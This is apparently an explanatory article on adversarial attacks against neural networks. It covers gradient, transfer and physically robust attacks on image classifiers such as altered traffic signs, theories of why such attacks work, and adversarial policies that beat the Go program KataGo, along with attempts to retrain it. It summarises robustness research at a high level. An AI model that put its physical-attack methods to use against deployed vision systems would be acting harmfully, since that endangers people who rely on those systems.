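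If the model returns only its final answer, the attacker can look for images close to the border between two classes, where a tiny change flips the label, and work out the border's direction from which changes flip it. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) builds a universal pattern from a model's decisions alone. These attacks are feasible against a program on the attacker's own computer or an online service that accepts thousands of images, but hardly feasible for a pedestrian, who can't show that many images to a passing car.

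An attacker without the model's weights has two options, according to Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*: estimating the model's gradients or using a transfer attack, which is built on a substitute model. A transfer attack needs no queries to the victim model, but its success depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the victim.

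Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred very well between similar undefended networks. They trained 12 networks on handwritten digits, differing only in the random choices made during training, and combined their answers. The group misclassified 87.9% of adversarial examples built against one of the 12 networks and 91.1% of those built against the whole group.

Mądry and colleagues found a larger gap with their resistant network. Seven steps of PGD using its own weights reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while the same attack built on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. When the copy had been trained only on ordinary images, the network's accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the 87.3% it achieved with no attack. The attack was therefore weaker without the network's own weights, especially when the copy had been trained differently.

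### Surviving a camera

A pattern on a real object reaches the classifier through a camera, which sees it from different distances and angles, in changing light, with blur and lost detail. Changes calculated for one exact image file usually don't survive this. Attackers get around the problem by including the camera's variations in the calculation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this approach under the name Expectation Over Transformation, which amounts to

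$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f_w(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where *T* is a range of possible viewing conditions and each *t* is one of them, such as a sign seen from the left at dusk. At every step the attack program draws a batch of random conditions, simulates how the object would look in each, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. Changes that help from only one viewpoint cancel out in the average, and those that help from nearly all of them accumulate. The method also works for solid objects if the program simulates their shape. The researchers used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

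Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, measured how much it helps to average over viewing conditions when optimising an attack. They attacked their own classifier of German traffic signs, with full access to its weights, and then randomly changed the perspective, brightness and size of the resulting images. After these changes, 89.75% of the examples from a standard attack that ignored viewing conditions stopped working, compared with 3.6% of those optimised over such conditions. They also set a minimum size for the attacker's change to the image, because very faint patterns disappear in printing and filming. Physical attacks therefore tend to be visible, and the attacker has to disguise them as something harmless, such as a logo or graffiti.

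They then printed signs and drove past them with a camera behind the windscreen. Their software gave altered traffic signs the attacker's chosen label in 95.74% of the video frames where it detected a sign. For altered logos the figure was 56.60%, well below the "over 95%" in the paper's summary. The test covered two printed samples of each kind, and the classifier had no control over the car. It showed that a printed pattern can still fool a classifier when filmed from a moving car, but not that it would mislead a commercial car.

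### Why do such inputs exist?

Researchers don't agree on why networks have this weakness. They first suspected the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like the linear classifier in the example above. Engineers prefer nearly linear units because they are easy to train, and the rule that replaces negative totals with zero is a straight line on either side of zero. The success of FGSM, which treats the network as linear, supports this view. So does their finding that one network's scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines as ε increased.

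A less linear type of network gives confident answers only near patterns it has learned. It still misread 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Such networks don't generalise well, though.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this explanation more directly. A network of such units consists of many linear pieces, and if the explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lay on different pieces, and that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. It concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. That seems right for the strict version, but neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, and small aligned changes would then still add up.

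Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They suggested that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a change that lines up with one network's weights roughly lines up with another's. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that their explanation didn't account for every shared mistake.

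Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced both the weakness and its transfer to the data instead. They define a feature as any function *g* that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change:

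$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A network can recognize a dog by the shape of its ears, which is robust to small changes in the image. A faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of dogs may be just as useful, but a tiny change can reverse it. Networks learn both kinds of feature because training reinforces anything that lowers the average error. An attacker can reverse the brittle features without changing the ones that people notice.

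"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a main experiment in which each CIFAR-10 training image was given a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network assign it a randomly chosen wrong label. The image was then stored under that label. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships, for example. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered, correctly labelled test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, each class was always given the same wrong label of its own, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still got 43.7% right. The adversarial changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

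This fits the evidence on transfer. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar brittle features, so a change that reverses a feature in one is likely to reverse it in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the original adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that many brittle features are entangled with robust ones, so they may be less alien than the speckled patterns make them seem.

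Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that brittle features don't account for every adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with examples designed to fool one network but not others trained the same way. A network trained on these examples scored 11.3%, about the same as guessing. The paper calls such examples adversarial bugs, meaning that they exploit flaws peculiar to one set of weights.

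Comparing the judgements of four sister networks before and after each successful attack shows how common bugs are. With a budget of 1 step in 255, about 64% of successful examples hardly affected the sister networks. At 8 steps the share was 0.2%. Bugs are also fragile. Flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the image restored the correct label about 86% of the time, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples still worked after the same changes. Bugs are therefore of little use to an attacker who lacks the weights or whose pattern has to pass through a camera. These results come from small images and one family of network designs, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

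A newer account, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), examines the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and in an ordinary network each such set varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Most images in the "cat" set look like random noise to a person. Because such a set spreads in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it.

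Among 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had smaller sets, as the researchers had predicted, though even the most resistant had sets of about 250 dimensions. The correlation doesn't establish whether one causes the other, since training on adversarial examples could both shrink the sets and improve resistance. This account is compatible with the other two because it describes where the wrong answers lie, not how training put them there.

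### Why games need another method

Attacks that make small changes to an input don't work in Go, because the rules don't allow such changes. Even an attacker who has the weights of the Go program KataGo has to search whole games of legal moves for a failure, so researchers train an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to beat one particular player.

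## How can a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained two adversarial policies against KataGo. The better policy won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to search deeply enough to beat any person, but it lost to a Go novice on the research team. It beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo badly misjudges, without playing well itself.

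### The rules that matter

On each turn, a player places a stone on an empty point of the 19-by-19 board or passes. The empty points directly beside a stone are its liberties. Touching stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties, and a player who fills a group's last liberty captures and removes the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty points can never be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a surrounded group dead if it can neither secure two such points nor break out. They often leave dead stones on the board, since capturing them would waste moves.

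The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player then scores one point for every stone they have on the board and every empty intersection that only their stones enclose, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules in these experiments skip that step and, with a narrow exception, count every stone still on the board as alive.

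### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability of being the one to play, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that the policy without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

Tree search improves on the policy by looking ahead. The program walks down a tree of possible continuations from the current position. At a position *x* where it is KataGo's turn, it follows the move to whichever next position *c* has the highest value of

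$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here *V̄*(*c*) is the average of the win estimates for *c* and everything examined beyond it, π(*c*) is the policy's probability for the move, *S* is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has hardly explored. On the opponent's turns, the program follows the move that looks worst for KataGo. When a walk, or visit, reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, the program updates the averages, and another walk begins. KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

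After each game of self-play, the training program adjusts the policy towards the moves that the search preferred and the value output towards the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search better. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

KataGo's self-play training can leave weaknesses because it covers only the positions that its own copies reach, which are a tiny part of the game. Self-play helps remove weaknesses in principle, because each copy gains by finding whatever beats the other. An idealised version provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

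Game theorists measure what remains as exploitability. For a fixed player *v*, it is

$$e(v)=\max_{a}\,u(a,v)-u^{*}$$

where *u*(*a*, *v*) is the average result that an opponent *a* gets against *v*, and *u*\* is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. A perfect player's exploitability is zero. Tests against a fixed set of opponents can't establish this, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because they can reward a program that beats those opponents but is itself easy to exploit.

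In small games, researchers can calculate exactly which opponent would do best against a given program. Timbers, Bard and colleagues note that this was possible for a form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2022). Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰, so the practical alternative is to train an opponent and see how well it does. Its result is a lower bound on how badly the program can be beaten, since a better opponent may exist.

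Tests that train opponents against a game-playing program suggest that self-play makes the program harder to exploit, but still exploitable. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. These opponents gained about one point a round against an early version of Solly, and less as its self-play continued. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several two-player training methods, including some that use a varied pool of opponents. A newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against every resulting policy.

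### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues gave their adversary grey-box access to KataGo's network, whose weights stayed frozen. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

The adversary's training differed from KataGo's in three ways. The adversary played against KataGo instead of against itself, which the researchers call victim-play. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its network was also much smaller, with six blocks of layers to KataGo's 40, and started with random weights.

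Second, the adversary's search drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's own policy, whereas ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves by the same estimates as the searcher. The adversary could therefore look ahead along lines that KataGo was likely to play, including its mistakes. This version ignored the search that KataGo runs before choosing a move. An exact version reran that search at every one of KataGo's turns, which multiplied the compute by the number of KataGo's visits.

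Third, the researchers used a curriculum of successively stronger victims, because a beginner that plays at random loses almost every game against a finished KataGo and has little to learn from. For the stronger attack, the adversary started against an early, weak version and moved on each time it won more than half its games. After ten earlier versions it reached the strongest one, whose visits then doubled in steps from 2 to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games at each step before moving on.

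### The pass attack

The first adversary trained against KataGo without search and won 99.9% of its games. Training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a graphics processor then common in AI research, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary claims one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. People would agree that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. Under the computer rules, however, the stones are alive until KataGo captures them, and the empty points around them count for nobody because they touch both colours. KataGo needs to spend some moves capturing the stones, but it passes. The adversary then passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead.

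In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its average lead at 134.5 points, but the adversary was one pass away from winning by an average of 86 points.

KataGo made a real error here, and the result isn't just a dispute over scoring. The researchers had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early, as people do, and it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others. But the attack works only against KataGo with little or no search, which isn't superhuman. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32. With the more exact form of its search, the adversary won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

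To force the adversary to find another way to win, the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,600 games against this patched version.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary trained against the patched KataGo and found a different weakness, which also exists in the unpatched program. It always used 600 visits a move. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

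| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman beyond about 128 visits, so the last four rows all show superhuman play. The estimate relies on linking results between different programs and a few matches with professionals, but 4,096 visits is far above that threshold. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games at that setting, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

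This adversary needed far more training than the first, about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

The researchers analysed one game in detail, in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits:

- White, the adversary, plays poor moves from the start. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passes 90% before move 10, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
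- At move 20, White begins to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards the square is dead. Elsewhere White stays near the edges, which leaves KataGo in control of the centre.
- From move 74, White uses its dead stones to help set up an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves it surrounds a black group that has formed a ring, a chain of stones that loops round and connects to itself.
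- At move 189, White closes the trap. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move, and would have won by a huge margin. Someone who had played for only a few months might have found it.
- The game lasts another 109 moves, but Black can no longer save the ring or make up for its loss.

In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The margins are wide because the adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap.

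Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, KataGo had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but delayed, in some cases because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, though often with moves that it might have played anyway to protect its lead.

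### Why more search doesn't solve it

Search averages the network's win estimates over the positions it explores. If the network rates the ring as safe in every position leading up to the capture, the averages don't change until the search reaches the capture itself. The researchers counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the fastest possible capture. They found an average of 6.4 moves when KataGo used little search and 8.4 when it used 10 million visits, which suggests that the adversary learned to set deeper traps for deeper searches.

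More visits still help. In ten positions where KataGo had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them when allowed 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when the researchers allowed it 1 billion. Search can also hide a network's faults from its developers. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a doctoral thesis (Grupen, 2023), found failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that search had hidden.

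### What happens inside the network

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that when a group forms a ring, the network may count the same liberties several times and so rate the group as very safe. Information about a group spreads through the network from point to point, layer by layer. In a ring it can travel all the way round, and the network cannot detect that it has come back to the start. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play would seldom correct the error.

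Wang and colleagues tested whether the network responds to the ring itself. They took positions containing a ring and broke it by recolouring or moving one or two stones, without changing the best move or which groups were safe. In two of the three pairs of positions, this dramatically altered the evaluations of many KataGo versions. The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. In one pair, the activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 of about 40. At layer 26, a few of the 256 channels, each holding one number per board point, differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in the other pairs. They showed nothing unusual when the researchers made a similar change to a position whose ring was already broken.

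This is good evidence that part of the network reacts to rings. It doesn't establish that these channels cause the misjudgement, which may begin in an earlier layer. The evidence is compatible with Wu's explanation but doesn't test whether the network counts liberties twice.

### From a program to a person

The adversary plays poorly against opponents other than KataGo. In more than 2,300 games against the public on the online Go server KGS, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Ordinary amateurs therefore beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played people, which may have handicapped it, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have made much difference.

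The strategy is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games, then carried out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine first placed a small group for the program to surround, then encircled the ring the program formed around it. Finally, Pelrine made the capture certain before the program defended, while holding enough of the board for the capture to decide the game.

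Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving it 3, 5 and 9 extra stones at the start. A professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to anyone. The attack also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These results show that someone far weaker than the program can win consistently, but Pelrine is a skilled player, so they don't show that a complete beginner could do the same.

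The trained adversary itself transferred much less well. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at settings the researchers expected to be superhuman. Its search kept predicting the replies KataGo would make, so it got the other programs' moves wrong, whereas a person can adapt the plan to the opponent. Even these low win rates are notable, because the best human players almost never beat such programs.

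### Similar failures in other games

Timbers and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, independently developed a similar method, which also trains an opponent by combining search with knowledge of a frozen victim's policy. They first tested it in small games with known exact solutions, where it usually came close to the best possible result. They then attacked a copy of AlphaZero at Go. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays somewhere between a top-300 professional and slightly above the best human, so this victim was weaker than KataGo at the settings in the table.

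The idea of an adversarial policy came from simulated robotics. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that control humanoid robots in two-player contests. The attacker had only black-box access and trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victims' training. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the trained adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner fall without being touched.

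The researchers then hid the adversary's position from the runner, and the runner won 99% of the time, whereas hiding an ordinary blocker made the runner do worse. The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Strange movement alone wasn't enough, since an opponent that moved at random won less than 1% of these contests. The method was less reliable in a sumo contest where falling over meant losing. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring and won 88%, 62% and 45% of its matches against three victims.

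In chess, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program, instead of training an opponent. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights can't change who is winning, so they compared the program's evaluations of 200,000 such boards before and after these changes, at 400 visits. Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of the boards and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. Swapping the colours and mirroring the board, a check that applies to any position, produced differences above 0.25 in only 0.01% of 400,000 positions.

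Increasing the search eightfold reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for contradictory evaluations found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's recommended move allowed a checkmate. But to exploit errors in individual positions, an opponent would have to steer a game into them, and Fluri and colleagues didn't test whether one could.

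Other attacks on game-playing programs assume powers that an opponent doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues cite 2017 work in which Sandy Huang and others misled programs that play Atari video games by slightly altering the screen images they receive, which an opponent in a match can't do. Wang and colleagues describe a similar study of Go, in which adding two chosen moves to the record of a game made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits, and object that someone who could force KataGo's moves could make it resign.

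The same reservation applies to *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), which tests an attack that removes legal options from a player's list before it chooses. This attack suits someone who controls the platform on which a program runs, not someone who plays against it. In a simplified poker game with 5,531 situations that the victim can tell apart, the victim lost an average of 0.09 per hand when left alone, 0.63 when options disappeared at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose what to remove. In a smaller version of the game, the attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker could not see the victim's private card. The loss was then 1.71, compared with 2.30 with the card visible and 0.98 for random removal.

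### Does an exploit prove only that play is imperfect?

Go is too complex for perfect play, so some opponent must be able to beat KataGo, and a program that trains for a million games against a frozen copy of it might be expected to find a way. On this view, the attack shows little more than that KataGo had weak spots, which Wang and colleagues accept was inevitable.

The objection would be convincing if the adversary were simply a better Go player, but it loses to novices. KataGo also loses groups to it that a beginner could have saved. Gleave and colleagues answer a similar objection by noting that self-play is supposed to make policies robust to opponents, yet policies that seem strong can still have serious failures that are hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the ring before.

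People have exploitable habits too, but a professional who lost a large group this way would watch for the trap in the next game. A program that doesn't learn between games will keep making the same misjudgement until its developers retrain it.

The objection is right that the attack doesn't undermine KataGo's record against opponents who try to play well. Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The evidence from other games doesn't settle whether they are, because the robots weren't superhuman and the chess study found errors without turning them into wins.

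For security, how hard the weakness is to exploit again matters more than how hard it was to find. Finding the cyclic attack took about six years of computing on one processor, but Pelrine needed only the game records to repeat it.

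## Why has retraining not fixed the Go programs?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began retraining the program against the cyclic attack in December 2022, and it stopped losing to the adversary that had exposed the weakness. Researchers then trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. All three defended programs beat the original adversary almost every time but often lost to adversaries trained against them.

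The team included several of the people who found the cyclic attack. It used the same method, but started from existing adversaries instead of random weights, which avoided much of the training.

### What would count as a fix?

Researchers can call an image classifier robust if no change to the image within a set limit, ε, alters its answer. Go has no such limit, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three other measures of robustness.

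Human robustness compares a program's worst errors with what people would do in its place. The definition assumes an all-knowing observer who can pause the program at any point and ask a person of ordinary skill to choose the next few moves. If that person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the program is not human-robust. The observer picks the moments because a person couldn't know in advance when the program was about to blunder. A program can lose to a much stronger player and still be human-robust, since an ordinary person taking over wouldn't help.

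Training-compute robustness is the cost of building a successful attacker. For a program π it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{T}\ \big\{\,\text{compute}(T)\ :\ a_T \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\big\}$$

where *T* is a method of training an opponent and *a*<sub>*T*</sub> is the opponent it produces, which may use no more computing per move than π. Nobody can try every training method, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on *R*. When *p* is 50%, that limit is never higher than the cost of training π itself, because a copy of π would win half its games. An attack is therefore informative only if it costs much less than that.

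Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results improve as it uses more search visits. Researchers compare its improvement against an adversary with its improvement against a copy of itself whose number of visits stays fixed. If extra visits help much less against the adversary, the program is not correcting its mistakes by searching longer.

### Training on hand-made positions

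Wu started some of KataGo's self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first, and their share rose to a few tenths of a percent as players on Go servers found other kinds of cyclic positions.

The table shows how the retrained networks did against adversaries that had trained against them. The last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train KataGo.

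| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of KataGo's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

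In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December 2023 network to the training data. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to a new cyclic adversary, which draws KataGo into forming a larger, oblong ring. At the same number of visits, it lost more often than the December network had, although its opponent took less computing to train. This doesn't show that KataGo had become more vulnerable, because the two networks faced different opponents, but 17 months of training on rings had not removed the weakness.

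Retraining did make the attack harder, since the undefended KataGo had lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. It also made KataGo harder to beat for Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten an earlier version by hand. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with one cyclic strategy. After studying the adversary that uses larger rings, Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

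The gift attack has nothing to do with rings. To find it, the researchers started from an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. The attack exploits a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. It works like this:

- KataGo adds a stone beside one of its own, so that the adversary can capture both. This is the gift.
- The adversary captures the two stones with one of its own, which KataGo would normally capture in return.
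- That recapture would restore the board to its state before the gift, so superko forbids it.
- The adversary uses its next move to make its group safe, although the group should have died.

By move 24 of one sample game at 512 visits, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when the gift was harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 344, the gift saved a large group of the adversary's stones. KataGo made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

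The gifts are hard to explain as bad luck or as a result of training without the relevant rule. KataGo had trained with superko, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing. But the attack becomes much less effective as KataGo searches more. Pelrine succeeded when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones.

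### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's retraining always lagged behind the attackers, because Wu could add only positions that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead by training both KataGo and its attacker themselves. They began with the undefended KataGo network of June 2022 and the cyclic adversary that beat it. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the current adversary stopped improving. KataGo played 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The researchers then froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or reached its compute limit.

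After each round of retraining, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just trained on, and it still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries play very poor Go, and each new adversary found another variation of the ring.

The last adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 42% when it used 65,536. Training the adversary over all rounds took 26% of the computing used to train that version of KataGo.

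That adversary had trained against KataGo in every round, whereas an outside attacker would see only the finished program. The researchers therefore trained another adversary without access to the intermediate versions. Training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. It also learned a cyclic attack, in which KataGo can fill its own group's last liberty. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary won only 4% of games, and further training stopped helping.

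The defence gave real protection against a new attacker when KataGo searched deeply, but little when it searched less. It also made KataGo somewhat weaker. The undefended version won 66% of its games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs known to fall for the cyclic attack probably all use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board, so a long chain of stones takes many layers to process. Wu suggested that such networks might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups.

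To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which each layer can combine information from any part of the board. They trained it from scratch on its own games and estimated that, at 32,768 visits, it played at the level of the best professionals. *Vision transformer*, another page on their website, describes three games against two professionals. The program won two of them at 65,536 visits.

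The original cyclic adversary, which had never played this program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at 65,536 visits.

This attack took more computation than training its target. Training the original adversary took 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, and the further training took about 409 more, while the transformer program itself took 563. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how much computation it would take to attack a transformer trained for as long as KataGo. It does show that a program can have the cyclic weakness without a convolutional network.

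The type of network may still affect how often the program fails. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The adversary had not trained against either network. After retraining, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary, but new adversaries still beat it, so the mixed network's advantage might not hold against an adversary trained to beat it.

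### Why do new rings keep working?

Part of Wu's explanation is that rings are rare in ordinary games, so training does little to push the network toward a harder method of counting liberties that also works on rings. In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu estimates that the network's suspected method, which goes wrong on rings, gives the right answer on more than 99.9% of the data from ordinary games.

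Adding rings to the training data helps, but rings vary enormously. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists some factors that matter when surrounded groups race to capture each other. Each group may have few or many liberties, some of them shared, and may enclose large or small spaces. Three or four groups may be involved at once. These factors combine in far more ways than a training set can cover. Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. An adversary needs to find only one kind of ring that KataGo still misjudges.

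The experiments fit this account well. One adversary learned to put a particular crossing shape inside the ring, another to make the ring very large, and another to keep the group inside it very small. People hardly notice these differences, because the same defence works against all of them, which is to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would get this right virtually every time, so none of the defended programs is human-robust. The nine-round experiment also suggests that the number of examples isn't the main problem. Adversarial games made up 18% of KataGo's training there, many times the share in its official training, and it still lost to unfamiliar rings.

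Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining has failed because self-play is too narrow. That may be part of the cause, but Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players and still misjudged rings. Wu points out that rings are also rare in human games, so both kinds of training seem to provide too few examples of them. The comparison is imperfect, because Ju and colleagues started their test games with the ring already on the board, so they didn't test whether an adversary could lure the network into forming one.

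Another possible explanation is the horizon effect, in which a program makes a mistake because the bad consequences lie beyond the point where its search stops. This helps explain why search doesn't correct KataGo's mistake, since Wang and colleagues found that their adversary set deeper traps when KataGo searched more deeply. But if the network judged the ring correctly, KataGo wouldn't need to search as far as the capture, so the horizon effect doesn't explain why the network misjudged the ring in the first place.

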